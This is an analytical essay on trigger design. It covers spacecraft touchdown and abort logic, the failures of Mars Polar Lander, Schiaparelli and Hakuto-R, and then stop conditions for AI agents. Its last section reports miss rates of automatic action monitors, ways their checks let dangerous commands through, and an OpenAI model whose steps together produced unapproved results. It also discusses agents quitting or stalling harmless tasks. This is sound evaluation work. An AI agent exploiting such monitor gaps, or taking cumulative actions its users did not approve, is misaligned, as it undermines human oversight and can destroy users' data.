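In March 2019, after the first touchdown, the team judged that the probe had collected enough material. JAXA's *Hayabusa2 reporter briefing* (2019) said the team would decide on a second touchdown after the crater experiment and that a third was very unlikely. Dust from the first touchdown had clouded the wide-angle camera and the short-range laser finder, cutting their sensitivity to about 70 per cent.

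By May, JAXA had set out the questions it would use to decide whether to attempt a second touchdown. It asked whether the risk was small enough, whether the expected value was high enough, and whether the clouded optics would cause trouble. It also asked whether engineers could map the ground well enough to design a safe landing, and whether they could drop a marker close to the target. JAXA answered these questions in June. Material from the crater had fallen across the chosen site, so a sample would very probably include rock from below the surface. The marker had landed about 3 metres from the centre. In its briefing of 25 June, JAXA also required that the rest of the mission be able to continue even if a second touchdown clouded the optics further.

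The last part of JAXA's *Approach to the 2nd touchdown*, "To go or not to go", weighs the scientific and engineering value of a second sample against the danger. The landing area had a radius of only 3.5 metres and was surrounded by dangerous boulders. After estimating the height of the rocks and building a three-dimensional map, the team concluded that the risk was no greater than for the first touchdown. The team's institute approved the attempt on 21 June, and JAXA as a whole approved it on 25 June.

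A second attempt had to be less risky than the first to be justified, because a crash would now have destroyed the sample already collected as well as the probe. The team was risking a main goal for an optional one, since JAXA's success criteria counted returning the capsule to Earth as part of full success and collecting material from below the surface as an extra.

The attempt could still be worthwhile. Suppose the first sample is worth 1 and the second 0.5, and a safe touchdown has a 90 per cent chance of collecting the second. Going down again then has the higher expected value if the risk of losing the probe is below about 31 per cent. If the second sample is worth only 0.05, the limit drops to about 4 per cent. JAXA published no figure for the risk, so outsiders can't check whether it was below the limit. But the team had just landed within 1 metre of its target and valued material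 from below the surface highly, so it had good reason to think the risk was well below the limit.

### New limits for clouded sensors

Landing again meant resetting several triggers. Because the camera and laser rangefinder were receiving less light, the probe had to be closer to the ground before it could use them.

| | First touchdown | Second touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| Start tracking the marker | 45 metres | 30 metres |
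| Start using the short-range laser finder | 28 metres | 17 metres |
| Final descent | Diagonal | Vertical |

At 30 metres the camera's view covered a smaller patch of ground, so the probe had to arrive within about 17 metres of the point above the marker, or within 11 metres if it was 10 metres too low. It arrived within 3 metres of that point.

The marker also looked dimmer. The team lowered the brightness at which the software would accept a spot as the marker, which made the marker easier to find but also easier to confuse with floating dust or a bright rock. So the engineers studied images from earlier descents to see how a real marker moved between frames, and adjusted how long a spot had to behave like one before the software accepted it. The laser finder's range error was predictable, so the software corrected for it. According to JAXA's July briefing, the team also added a time limit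 because the sequence now took place closer to the ground.

JAXA said in June that the new design was at least as safe as the first touchdown's but slightly less likely to collect a sample. In JAXA's *"Hayabusa2" Succeeds with its Second Touchdown!* (2019), Yuya Mimasu, who was responsible for controlling the probe's position, described the argument behind this trade-off. After many simulations, his group proposed a setting for the marker camera. Colleagues objected that it was too cautious and would make an abort more likely, so the group moved the timing to what he called "the razor's edge" of what it could allow.

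The two statements are compatible if the team first decided how much danger was acceptable and then looked for the setting that caused the fewest aborts, as OSIRIS-REx's engineers did. But a setting at the edge of acceptable danger leaves no margin for mistakes in the simulations. On 11 July the probe passed every checkpoint and landed 60 centimetres from its target.

### Disable the trigger or repair its input

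The two teams responded differently partly because they had different sensors. Hayabusa could descend without its obstacle sensors, which served only to raise an alarm. Hayabusa2 needed its altimeter to control the descent, so its engineers could not have ignored a faulty reading, and repair was their only realistic choice.

Hayabusa2's team also had more time. It could spend a month on the first repeat and two weeks on the second, and both times it knew the cause of the abort before it tried again. Hayabusa's team had six days between landings and a departure date within weeks. It knew only that its sensors were too sensitive, and it had already set them to their lowest sensitivity.

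Engineers should normally repair a trigger after an abort, because a repair keeps the protection. Repair is the right choice when they know why the input was wrong, can test the change on a descent that does not have to land, and will still have an attempt left afterwards. A repair can also introduce a new fault. The May 2019 abort came from a change meant to protect the altimeter, so a team should try a new setting in a rehearsal at the height where it will be used.

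Disabling a trigger is defensible when its alarms are almost unrelated to the danger and there is no time to improve them. The team should also have other evidence that the hazard is rare, such as close-up images of the site, and should be able to state how large the risk would have to be to make disabling the trigger the wrong choice. Hayabusa's team met most of these conditions on 26 November. It would not have met them on 20 November, when it had another scheduled attempt and no landing experience at the site.

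An inhibit that lasts a few seconds needs much less justification than one that covers a whole descent. Hayabusa2 also used a short inhibit. The burn that started its final drop shook the sampler horn, and the software detected touchdown by a change in the horn's length, so it could have registered the vibration as contact and fired the projectile too early. For the second touchdown, the team kept the detector off until 50 seconds after the burn. A camera image shows the probe still 8 metres up 81 seconds before contact, so the detector was working at least half a minute before the probe reached the ground.

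## Plan for bad data when a lander cannot abort

Hayabusa2's engineers could repair its altimeter after each abort because the probe had climbed back to a safe height. A Mars lander cannot climb back, because it arrives at several kilometres per second, drops its heat shield and parachute on the way down, and finishes its descent on engines planned to burn for well under a minute.

The European test lander Schiaparelli, which reached Mars in October 2016, could not have come close to returning to orbit. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the European Space Agency's report on its loss, lists nine thrusters of 400 newtons each and a mass of 280 kilograms at landing. Full thrust for the whole of the planned 30-second burn would have changed the lander's speed by less than 400 metres per second. Reaching orbit around Mars takes about 3,500 metres per second.

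Early in its powered descent, a lunar lander could in principle return to orbit because it still has most of its orbital speed and fuel. To land, it must shed about 1.7 kilometres per second, and to return to orbit from near the surface it would have to gain about the same amount. Apollo crews could abort almost all the way to the ground because their lander had a second engine with its own fuel, which robotic landers normally lack.

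If an abort is certain to destroy the craft, *a* equals 1 in the cost formula, and the risk of continuing cannot be higher. The trigger therefore never aborts, but it must still select how to continue.

| Fallback | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change to another sensor | A second sensor without the same fault | Usually some accuracy |
| Divert to another spot | A correct position and a map or image of safer ground | Fuel, and enough height to move sideways |
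| Hover | Correct height and speed | Each second uses fuel worth 1.6 metres per second of speed on the Moon, or 3.7 on Mars |
| Land on the last good estimate | Inertial sensors, which track motion without looking at the ground | An error that grows with time |

The right choice is whichever leaves the lowest risk of losing the craft, even if that risk is high.

Landing on the last good estimate can be part of the normal plan. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was to switch off its radar at about 40 metres and rely on its gyroscopes and accelerometers from there, according to *Mars Polar Lander*, a description of its landing sequence. The lander would slow to 2.4 metres per second and hold that speed until touchdown. The last 40 metres would take about nine seconds, so an error of 0.2 metres per second in the estimated speed would put the estimated height off by less than 2 metres, compared with 24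 metres over two minutes.

All of these fallbacks fail if the software has the wrong height, speed or orientation and cannot detect the error. Two landers crashed for that reason, and Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software accepted a false touchdown signal.

### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal one minute old

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, just before it entered the atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had to work from design documents and ground tests. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names an early engine shutdown as the probable cause. The board had little doubt about this cause, but without data from the descent it could not rule out six other failures.

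Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so engineers chose a fast rule: two readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart, from any one leg. The software was supposed to use these readings only below 40 metres. JPL reconstructs what probably happened instead:

1. At about 1,500 metres the legs swung out, and the jolt made the sensors signal touchdown for a few hundredths of a second.
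2. Where two readings in a row caught the pulse, the software stored "touchdown" for that leg.
3. The pulse ended, but the software did not erase the stored value.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was signalling touchdown at that moment. None was, so it passed them all as healthy.
5. It then applied the shutdown rule to the stored value and cut the engines.

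The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped. It would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

The health check used the current reading, while the shutdown rule used the stored one. A sensor stuck at "touchdown" would have failed the check. Engineers had tested that case successfully, which gave them some confidence in the software, but they had not tested a brief pulse.

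Such pulses were common, and in tests they typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths the chance rises evenly, so a 12-millisecond pulse covers two readings about 20% of the time. Engineers deployed the legs of a similar lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. In each test, one leg produced a pulse of at least 25 milliseconds, and a pulse from a single leg was enough to register a false touchdown.

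There was no time to fix this with a longer persistence rule. A 33-millisecond pulse can cover four readings, so the rule would have needed five. Five readings take 40 to 50 milliseconds after contact, which leaves at most 10 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond limit for stopping the engines.

Requiring two legs to agree would also have delayed the shutdown. At 2.4 metres per second the lander sinks 12 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so the shutdown would have come too late if a slope or rock left the second foot more than 12 centimetres above the ground at first contact. Either rule would have prevented some false touchdowns, but would also have tipped the lander over in some landings that would otherwise have succeeded.

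The software could instead have ignored any touchdown signal while the estimated height was above a few metres. That would have saved the lander if the board is right about the cause. But if the height estimate were too high, the software would ignore a real touchdown and leave the engines running on the ground.

The best remedy had no such drawback. The team preparing a lander for 2001 added one line of code that reset the stored value before each new test of the readings. The reset doesn't delay detection of a true touchdown, since it discards only outdated evidence.

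Several people had a chance to find the mistake earlier. The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but the software requirements omitted this rule, so nobody tested it. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, which might have revealed the fault if the sensors had been wired correctly. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet to check it, but they did not repeat the deployment.

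Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The contractor's description of the software satisfied them, but the software did not work as described. An engineer found the fault only during a test of the 2001 lander, after pressing the touchdown button too early and letting go. The engines shut down anyway.

### Schiaparelli: a height below the ground

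Schiaparelli transmitted data during its descent, so investigators could follow its failure almost second by second. Its parachute opened at 12 kilometres and 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As the parachute filled, the craft began to swing about 2.5 times a second. The sensor that measured its rotation reached the top of its range and flagged the reading as saturated.

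While the flag was up, the software used exactly that maximum rate as the craft's turning rate. But at 2.5 swings a second the motion reverses every 0.2 seconds. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the software kept adding rotation in one direction while the craft swung back and forth, until its orientation estimate was off by about 165 degrees. By that estimate the lander was almost upside down, but it soon hung nearly straight below its parachute, swinging by less than 3 degrees.

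The radar worked properly. It measured the distance to the ground along the craft's own axis, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get a height. At an estimated tilt of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a measured distance of 5 kilometres would give a height of about −4.8 kilometres. The software did not check whether the height was plausible.

The software did compare the changes in height and speed measured by the radar with those from the inertial sensors. This check correctly failed for more than five seconds, until a time limit overrode it. The software then accepted the radar data because the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar. It also kept the orientation estimate, which had caused the disagreement.

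| Time on 19 October 2016 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Command to open the parachute |
| 14:46:19 | Radar on |
| 14:46:46 | Time limit overrides the failed check |
| 14:46:49 | Back shell and parachute released |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres up |
| 14:47:28 | Impact at about 150 metres per second |
| 14:48:05 | Planned touchdown |

The thrusters were to stop once the lander's energy, calculated from its height and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. A large negative height estimate immediately met that condition. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the burn lasted 3 seconds instead of 30. The software then switched on the systems meant for use on the ground.

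A rule that rejected heights below −50 metres would have caught the error, which was a value of minus several kilometres. The limit could not have been zero, because noise can push a correct reading slightly below zero in the last metre or so, when the lander most needs its radar.

Even if the software had caught the error, it would still have needed a way to respond. Rejecting the radar would have left the lander with no height estimate. Comparing two sources shows that one is wrong but not which one, and in this case the designers had decided in advance which to keep.

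Other evidence on board suggested that the lander was roughly upright. The radar faced the ground only in that position, so steady echoes were hard to reconcile with a lander on its back. A parachute also holds a craft upright. The software could have discarded its orientation estimate and assumed that the lander was hanging straight down. If the lander was actually swinging 3 degrees from vertical, that assumption would cause an error of about 5 metres in a height of 3.7 kilometres.

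The same reset could do harm if a gust tilted a healthy lander. At a tilt of 30 degrees, assuming the lander was upright would make the estimated height 15 per cent too large, and the engines could start too late. The designers could have avoided most such cases by allowing the reset only when the estimated tilt was more than 90 degrees, a tilt that is very unlikely under an open parachute.

They could also have limited how long the software kept using the maximum rate. A shorter limit would have reduced the error from a brief overload, but it would also have made the software underestimate the turn if the craft really was spinning that fast. Tolker-Nielsen lists how long the flag stayed up as one of the root causes. Another was the computer model of the parachute, which left out sideways movement as the parachute filled, so the simulations understated the risk of such a violent swing.

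BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that the investigators thought the craft could still have landed safely after the first error if other checks had been in place. The timeline supports this view, because the radar was giving good distances for 27 seconds before the time limit expired, while the parachute was still attached.

### ispace: a correct height that the software rejected

The report on Mars Polar Lander also warns of a failure that the board thought had probably not happened. The software compared the radar's first speed measurement with its own inertial estimate before using it, and rejected the measurement if they differed too much. JPL points out that if the inertial estimate was badly wrong, the software would reject every radar reading for the rest of the descent. The team had increased the allowed difference in the month before arrival to make this less likely.

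The software had no plan for what to do if it kept rejecting radar readings. JPL recommended adding one, and also collecting several readings that agreed with each other before comparing any of them with the estimate. Schiaparelli's designers did plan for repeated rejection, but their plan led to the wrong conclusion. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in 2023 when the software rejected correct readings and did not go back to them.

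On 25 April that year the lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, was descending towards a site inside the Atlas crater. As it crossed the rim, the ground dropped away by about 3 kilometres. The lander's laser rangefinder measured the drop correctly, according to Mehta in *Moon Monday #129*. ispace explained after the crash that the software had found a larger gap than expected between this reading and its own estimate, classified the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude data from then on. The company had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed.

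The lander then carried out its whole landing sequence far above the ground. Gizmodo reports that its estimated altitude was close to zero when it was about 5 kilometres up. It had slowed to about 2 miles per hour (0.9 metres per second). It ran out of fuel and fell, hitting the crater at more than 200 miles per hour (320 kilometres per hour), according to Deccan Herald. The cliff accounts for only about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error. Some of the rest may have come from drift in the inertial estimate, which the software could no longer correct.

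ispace traced the problem back to a change of landing site at the time of the critical design review in February 2021. Universe Today reports that the simulations lacked adequate information about the ground around the new site. As can happen with a rocket's abort limits, a gap in the simulations made a normal reading look like a fault.

The software could have used the readings after the jump to check whether the sensor was broken. A momentary glitch disappears, a stuck sensor repeats the same number, and a working altimeter over lower ground gives a new height that then shrinks at the rate the lander is descending. The software could have ignored the altimeter at the jump and started using it again after, for example, ten seconds of readings that matched the lander's measured motion.

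That rule would also readmit a sensor with a constant error. If a faulty altimeter suddenly began to read 3 kilometres too high but otherwise worked normally, the software would accept it and the lander would brake too late. The software could distinguish this fault from a real drop in the terrain by using a stored terrain profile, which would predict the drop at the crater's rim. A lander slightly off course would reach the rim earlier or later than predicted, so the limit would have to be looser near the rim than over a plain.

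The software could have used one more contradiction at the end of the descent. If a lander's estimated height is zero and it is sinking at almost 1 metre per second, it should touch the ground within seconds. If it has not done so after ten, the height estimate is probably wrong, and the software should check the altimeter again. On the Moon, the wait uses enough fuel to change the lander's velocity by about 16 metres per second. The check could raise a false alarm if the contact sensors missed a very soft touchdown, but the altimeter would then also read close to zero.

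By then it might have been too late. Descending the rest of the way at the same speed would have taken an hour and a half. Even the most fuel-efficient descent from 5 kilometres, a free fall with a sudden stop at the end, needs enough fuel to change the lander's speed by 127 metres per second, as much as hovering for 80 seconds. A check in the first minute after the lander passed the crater rim would have saved that fuel.

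ispace changed its software and chose the approach for its second lander carefully, as its chief technology officer told reporters in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. That lander crashed in June 2025 from a different fault. By ispace's account, the laser rangefinder began to deliver valid readings too late for the lander to slow down in time. The company blamed the instrument but did not establish exactly why it had performed so poorly, so that explanation is still incomplete. A more tolerant filter could not have helped, because there was nothing for it to let through.

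### Landing with less than planned

As NASA's Perseverance rover descended to Mars in February 2021, its computer matched camera images with a stored map and then steered to the safest spot within reach. The rover had to land somewhere, so it used its hazard map to choose a site, whereas OSIRIS-REx used its map to decide whether to continue. If the matching had failed, Perseverance would have landed using radar and inertial sensors, as the Curiosity rover had in 2012.

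NASA's engineers estimated that the chance of landing safely at the chosen site was about 99 per cent with the map and 80 to 85 per cent without it. Losing the map would have made a crash 15 to 20 times as likely, but continuing the landing would still have been right.

When a lander cannot abort, its computer should also accept less certain matches. Suppose the risk of a crash is 1 per cent with a correct match, 18 per cent with no match and 35 per cent with a wrong one, which could steer the craft towards a hazard. The 35 per cent figure is invented. The computer should then use any match that is more likely to be right than wrong. If the craft could abort safely and with little loss, a match only slightly more likely to be right than wrong would be a good reason to abort.

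India's space agency, ISRO, lost the Vikram lander in September 2019. The engines had produced more thrust than expected, and the software could not turn the craft quickly enough to correct the growing errors while it aimed for a site about 500 by 500 metres. For Chandrayaan-3, which landed in August 2023, ISRO enlarged the target to about 4 by 2.4 kilometres, nearly 40 times the area. It also strengthened the legs, added fuel and fitted a laser instrument to measure speed directly.

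With a larger target, the software has to correct fewer errors, and stronger legs make some hard landings acceptable. These changes reduce the harm from a trigger's mistakes without making the trigger more accurate. A larger target also requires a larger area of safe ground, which OSIRIS-REx's team could not find on Bennu. Chandrayaan-3 landed successfully, but one landing doesn't show how much of the extra tolerance it needed.

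Japan's SLIM lander needed its fault tolerance in January 2024, when it lost the nozzle of one of its two main engines, and much of its thrust, about 50 metres above the Moon. The software detected the problem and continued on the other engine. The lander drifted east and touched down about 55 metres from its target. Its vertical speed was low, but its sideways speed and tilt were outside the design limits, so it came to rest on its nose with its solar panels facing the wrong way. It still sent back pictures, and it started working again when sunlight reached the panels.

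A fallback plan needs to rank the lander's requirements, as SLIM shows. With less thrust than planned, SLIM could not meet them all, and a low vertical speed mattered more to its survival than the exact landing spot.

### Recent lunar landings

Companies working for NASA have since produced more examples. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, counts four missions flown under the agency's commercial lunar programme. Only Firefly's Blue Ghost 1, in March 2025, was a full success. It steered away from hazards during its final descent and landed upright. Intuitive Machines' IM-1 and IM-2 both fell over when they landed, and the fourth mission had a propulsion failure and never attempted a landing.

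Both Intuitive Machines landers had trouble with their laser altimeters. On IM-1, in February 2024, nobody had released a safety switch before launch, so the lasers could not fire, and the lander navigated with its cameras and inertial sensors instead. It hit harder than planned and tipped over, but kept working for days. On IM-2, in March 2025, the company found noise in the altimeter's signal, and said that long shadows and the unfamiliar appearance of craters from low altitude had also made navigation harder. IM-2 operated for less than a day. These are the company's own findings, and it is uncertain how much the altimeter contributed.

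The two flights suggest that a lander can survive losing its altimeter if other sensors still give a fair estimate of its speed, though it may tip over. Two flights this different are too little evidence to tell how often a lander would survive.

As of late October 2026, no robotic lander had added to this evidence that year. China had postponed its Chang'e-7 mission hours before launch. NASA had hoped to send up four commercial landers during the year, but none had launched.

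The table covers all the landers with a known or probable fault in their data, and SLIM, whose fault was in an engine.

| Lander | Fault | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable) | Brief false touchdown signal, stored for a minute | Cut the engines at 40 metres | Lost |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Rotation sensor at its maximum, then a wrong orientation and a negative height | Overrode a failed check, dropped the parachute and stopped the thrusters at 3.7 kilometres | Crashed |
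| ispace Mission 1, 2023 | None in the altimeter; the ground dropped by 3 kilometres | Rejected the altimeter for the rest of the descent | Ran out of fuel and crashed |
| SLIM, 2024 | Lost an engine nozzle at about 50 metres | Continued on the other engine and drifted off target | Landed on its nose and worked |
| IM-1, 2024 | Laser altimeter unavailable | Landed using cameras and inertial sensors | Fell over but worked for days |
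| IM-2, 2025 (company's findings) | Noisy laser altimeter, with difficult lighting | Continued the landing | Fell over and worked for less than a day |
| ispace Mission 2, 2025 (cause partly explained) | Valid altimeter readings came late | Braked too late | Crashed |

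## Apply the method to stop conditions for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. A stop condition is the agent's equivalent of an abort trigger, a rule that halts the agent, makes it ask a person, or undoes some of its work. It raises a false alarm when it stops a harmless action and misses a hazard when it allows an action the user would not have wanted, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

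Unlike a Mars lander, an agent can usually stop and wait, so many false alarms do little harm. But a long task can involve hundreds of actions, and few people will check that many carefully.

### Telling agents to quit or ask

The simplest stop condition is an instruction to the agent. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks. In each task, a user made an incomplete request for something risky, such as moving money or unlocking a door. Another model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

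Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the requirement raised it by 0.40. With the requirement, average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, but the models differed widely:

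| Model | Share of tasks it quit when required to | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The small loss of helpfulness is partly due to the test. Most of the models already scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so their scores could not fall much. An agent that quits at once also gets the top safety score, because it has done nothing risky. The study shows that the instruction reduces missed hazards, but because every task contained a hazard, it can't show how many harmless tasks the instruction would make an agent abandon.

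An agent that lacks information can sometimes complete a task by asking a question instead of stopping. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took 300 programming and database-query tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. The agent could ask a simulated person for them. Models given all the information solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks within three tries, but only 5 to 39 per cent when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

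The best model on those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61 per cent of the gaps, and 54 per cent of its questions concerned a real gap. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps, though much the same share of its questions were useful. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36 per cent. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask about more of the gaps and waste fewer questions, which is equivalent to giving a spacecraft a better sensor.

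An agent can also ask a question too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a piece of information from the agent and supplied it at a fixed point in the task. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three tries, for the task set that showed the strongest effect.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing source of data |
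|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The decision window closes early for an agent that does not know its goal, because everything it does afterwards depends on that goal. In Gulati and colleagues' programming tasks, supplying a missing rule 90 per cent of the way through still raised the success rate from 56 to 68 per cent. This contradicts their conclusion that information of any kind does more harm than good after the midpoint. The groups were small, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

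In another 300 sessions, the agents chose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was missing, the models that did ask usually asked too late.

### People who approve by habit

The other traditional stop condition makes the agent wait for a person's approval before each risky command. Anthropic tested this in its coding agent, Claude Code, by paying 1,053 testers to do a coding job and replacing one harmless approval request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check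 blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they may have cared less than they would about their own files. But records of real use also suggest that users approve commands out of habit. They approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but users at least do not approve everything an agent proposes.

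*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of cases where files had already been harmed and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines more than trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn a threshold that nobody deliberately chose.

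### Automatic approval and its error rates

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second model to check the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged.

| | False alarms in 10,000 real actions | Misses among 52 real unwanted actions | Misses among 1,000 simulated data leaks |
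|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like a persistence rule, cutting false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubling the misses. The estimate rests on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for both stages combined could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

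If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the cost formula implies that adding the second stage is better unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. After a block, the agent usually tries another way, so a false alarm may take less than a minute to get past. At a minute each, 780 false alarms would add up to 13 hours. Losing a company's customer records would be far worse than that, so the first stage alone would be the better trigger for actions that could lose them. For actions that risk only a scratch file, the second stage is clearly worthwhile. Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

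False alarms should be kept rare even when each one forces only a retry, because they can lead people to switch the alarm off, as Hayabusa's team did with its obstacle trigger. OpenAI writes about its automatic code reviewer that people bypass a safeguard if it is slow or noisy. It set the reviewer to report a suspected bug only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the damage from a false alarm, and it accepted a few more missed bugs as a result.

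OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions crossing a set boundary. The paper lists destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those the reviewer should block. According to the published results, as relayed in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of the actions it saw and caught 90.3 per cent of those that went beyond what the user wanted. The remaining 0.9 per cent in the first figure is not a false-alarm rate, because the reviewer was presumably right to block some of those actions.

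A developer's figures may not hold for other work. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by Ji and colleagues, who gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of a software project. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 81 per cent, and blocked 20 per cent of the safe ones. It allows some kinds of action without a check, and the published rates imply that 51 of the dangerous actions bypassed the checking model in this way, so a better model would not have caught them.

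### Judge the effect instead of the command

All these checks judge a command by its text, but a short command can run a long program that does something the text doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a check called Caper that runs the command before judging it. Caper stores a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

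To measure false alarms and missed hazards, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file. They paired each with a second task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the checking model saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
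| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observing the effects reduced both false alarms and missed hazards, as a better sensor does. This result comes from one set of tasks, which suits the method because the trial run reveals a danger that is not visible in the text. The method would help less with a program that behaves differently the second time it runs, and it cannot recall a message that has already left the computer.

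### A small error rate over a long task

Small false-alarm rates add up over a long task, as the small risks at each altitude add up over a rocket's flight. Suppose a stop condition has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per action, and each false alarm halts the task. If the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 harmless actions all get through is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. False alarms would halt the other 63 per cent of such tasks.

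| False-alarm rate per action | Needless stop in 100 actions | Needless stop in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

To keep the chance of a needless stop to 5 per cent over 1,000 actions, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 20,000 actions. Checking that rate would take about 60,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, six times as many as Anthropic used.

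In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a check that wrongly flags one command will probably flag the next similar one. If false alarms came in groups of five at the same average rate of 0.1 per cent, only about 18 per cent of 1,000-action tasks would have any, but those tasks would usually have five or more.

Anthropic's auto mode does not end a task over a single false alarm. It blocks the action and lets the agent carry on, returning control to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, three independent false alarms in a row would occur in about one 1,000-action task in 16,000. But false alarms may not be independent, because the agent's next attempt at a blocked step will often resemble the first. If each false block gave the next attempt a 50 per cent chance of being blocked too, around 60 per cent of 1,000-action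 tasks would reach the limit. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent can find a different way to proceed, and Anthropic does not publish that rate.

The companies do publish how much less often work stops. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That measures the time people save, but some of the avoided interruptions may have been useful.

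### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Some hazards show up only over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but the steps together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

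Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

Wald's method of combining evidence shows why the sequence of an agent's actions can matter. Suppose one run in 1,000 is heading for trouble, and a slightly odd action is three times as likely in such a run as in a normal one. One odd action raises the risk to 0.3 per cent, too little to justify most interruptions. Five raise it to nearly 20 per cent if they are independent. But an unusual, harmless job can make every step look odd, and a monitor that treats those steps as independent evidence will stop the job needlessly.

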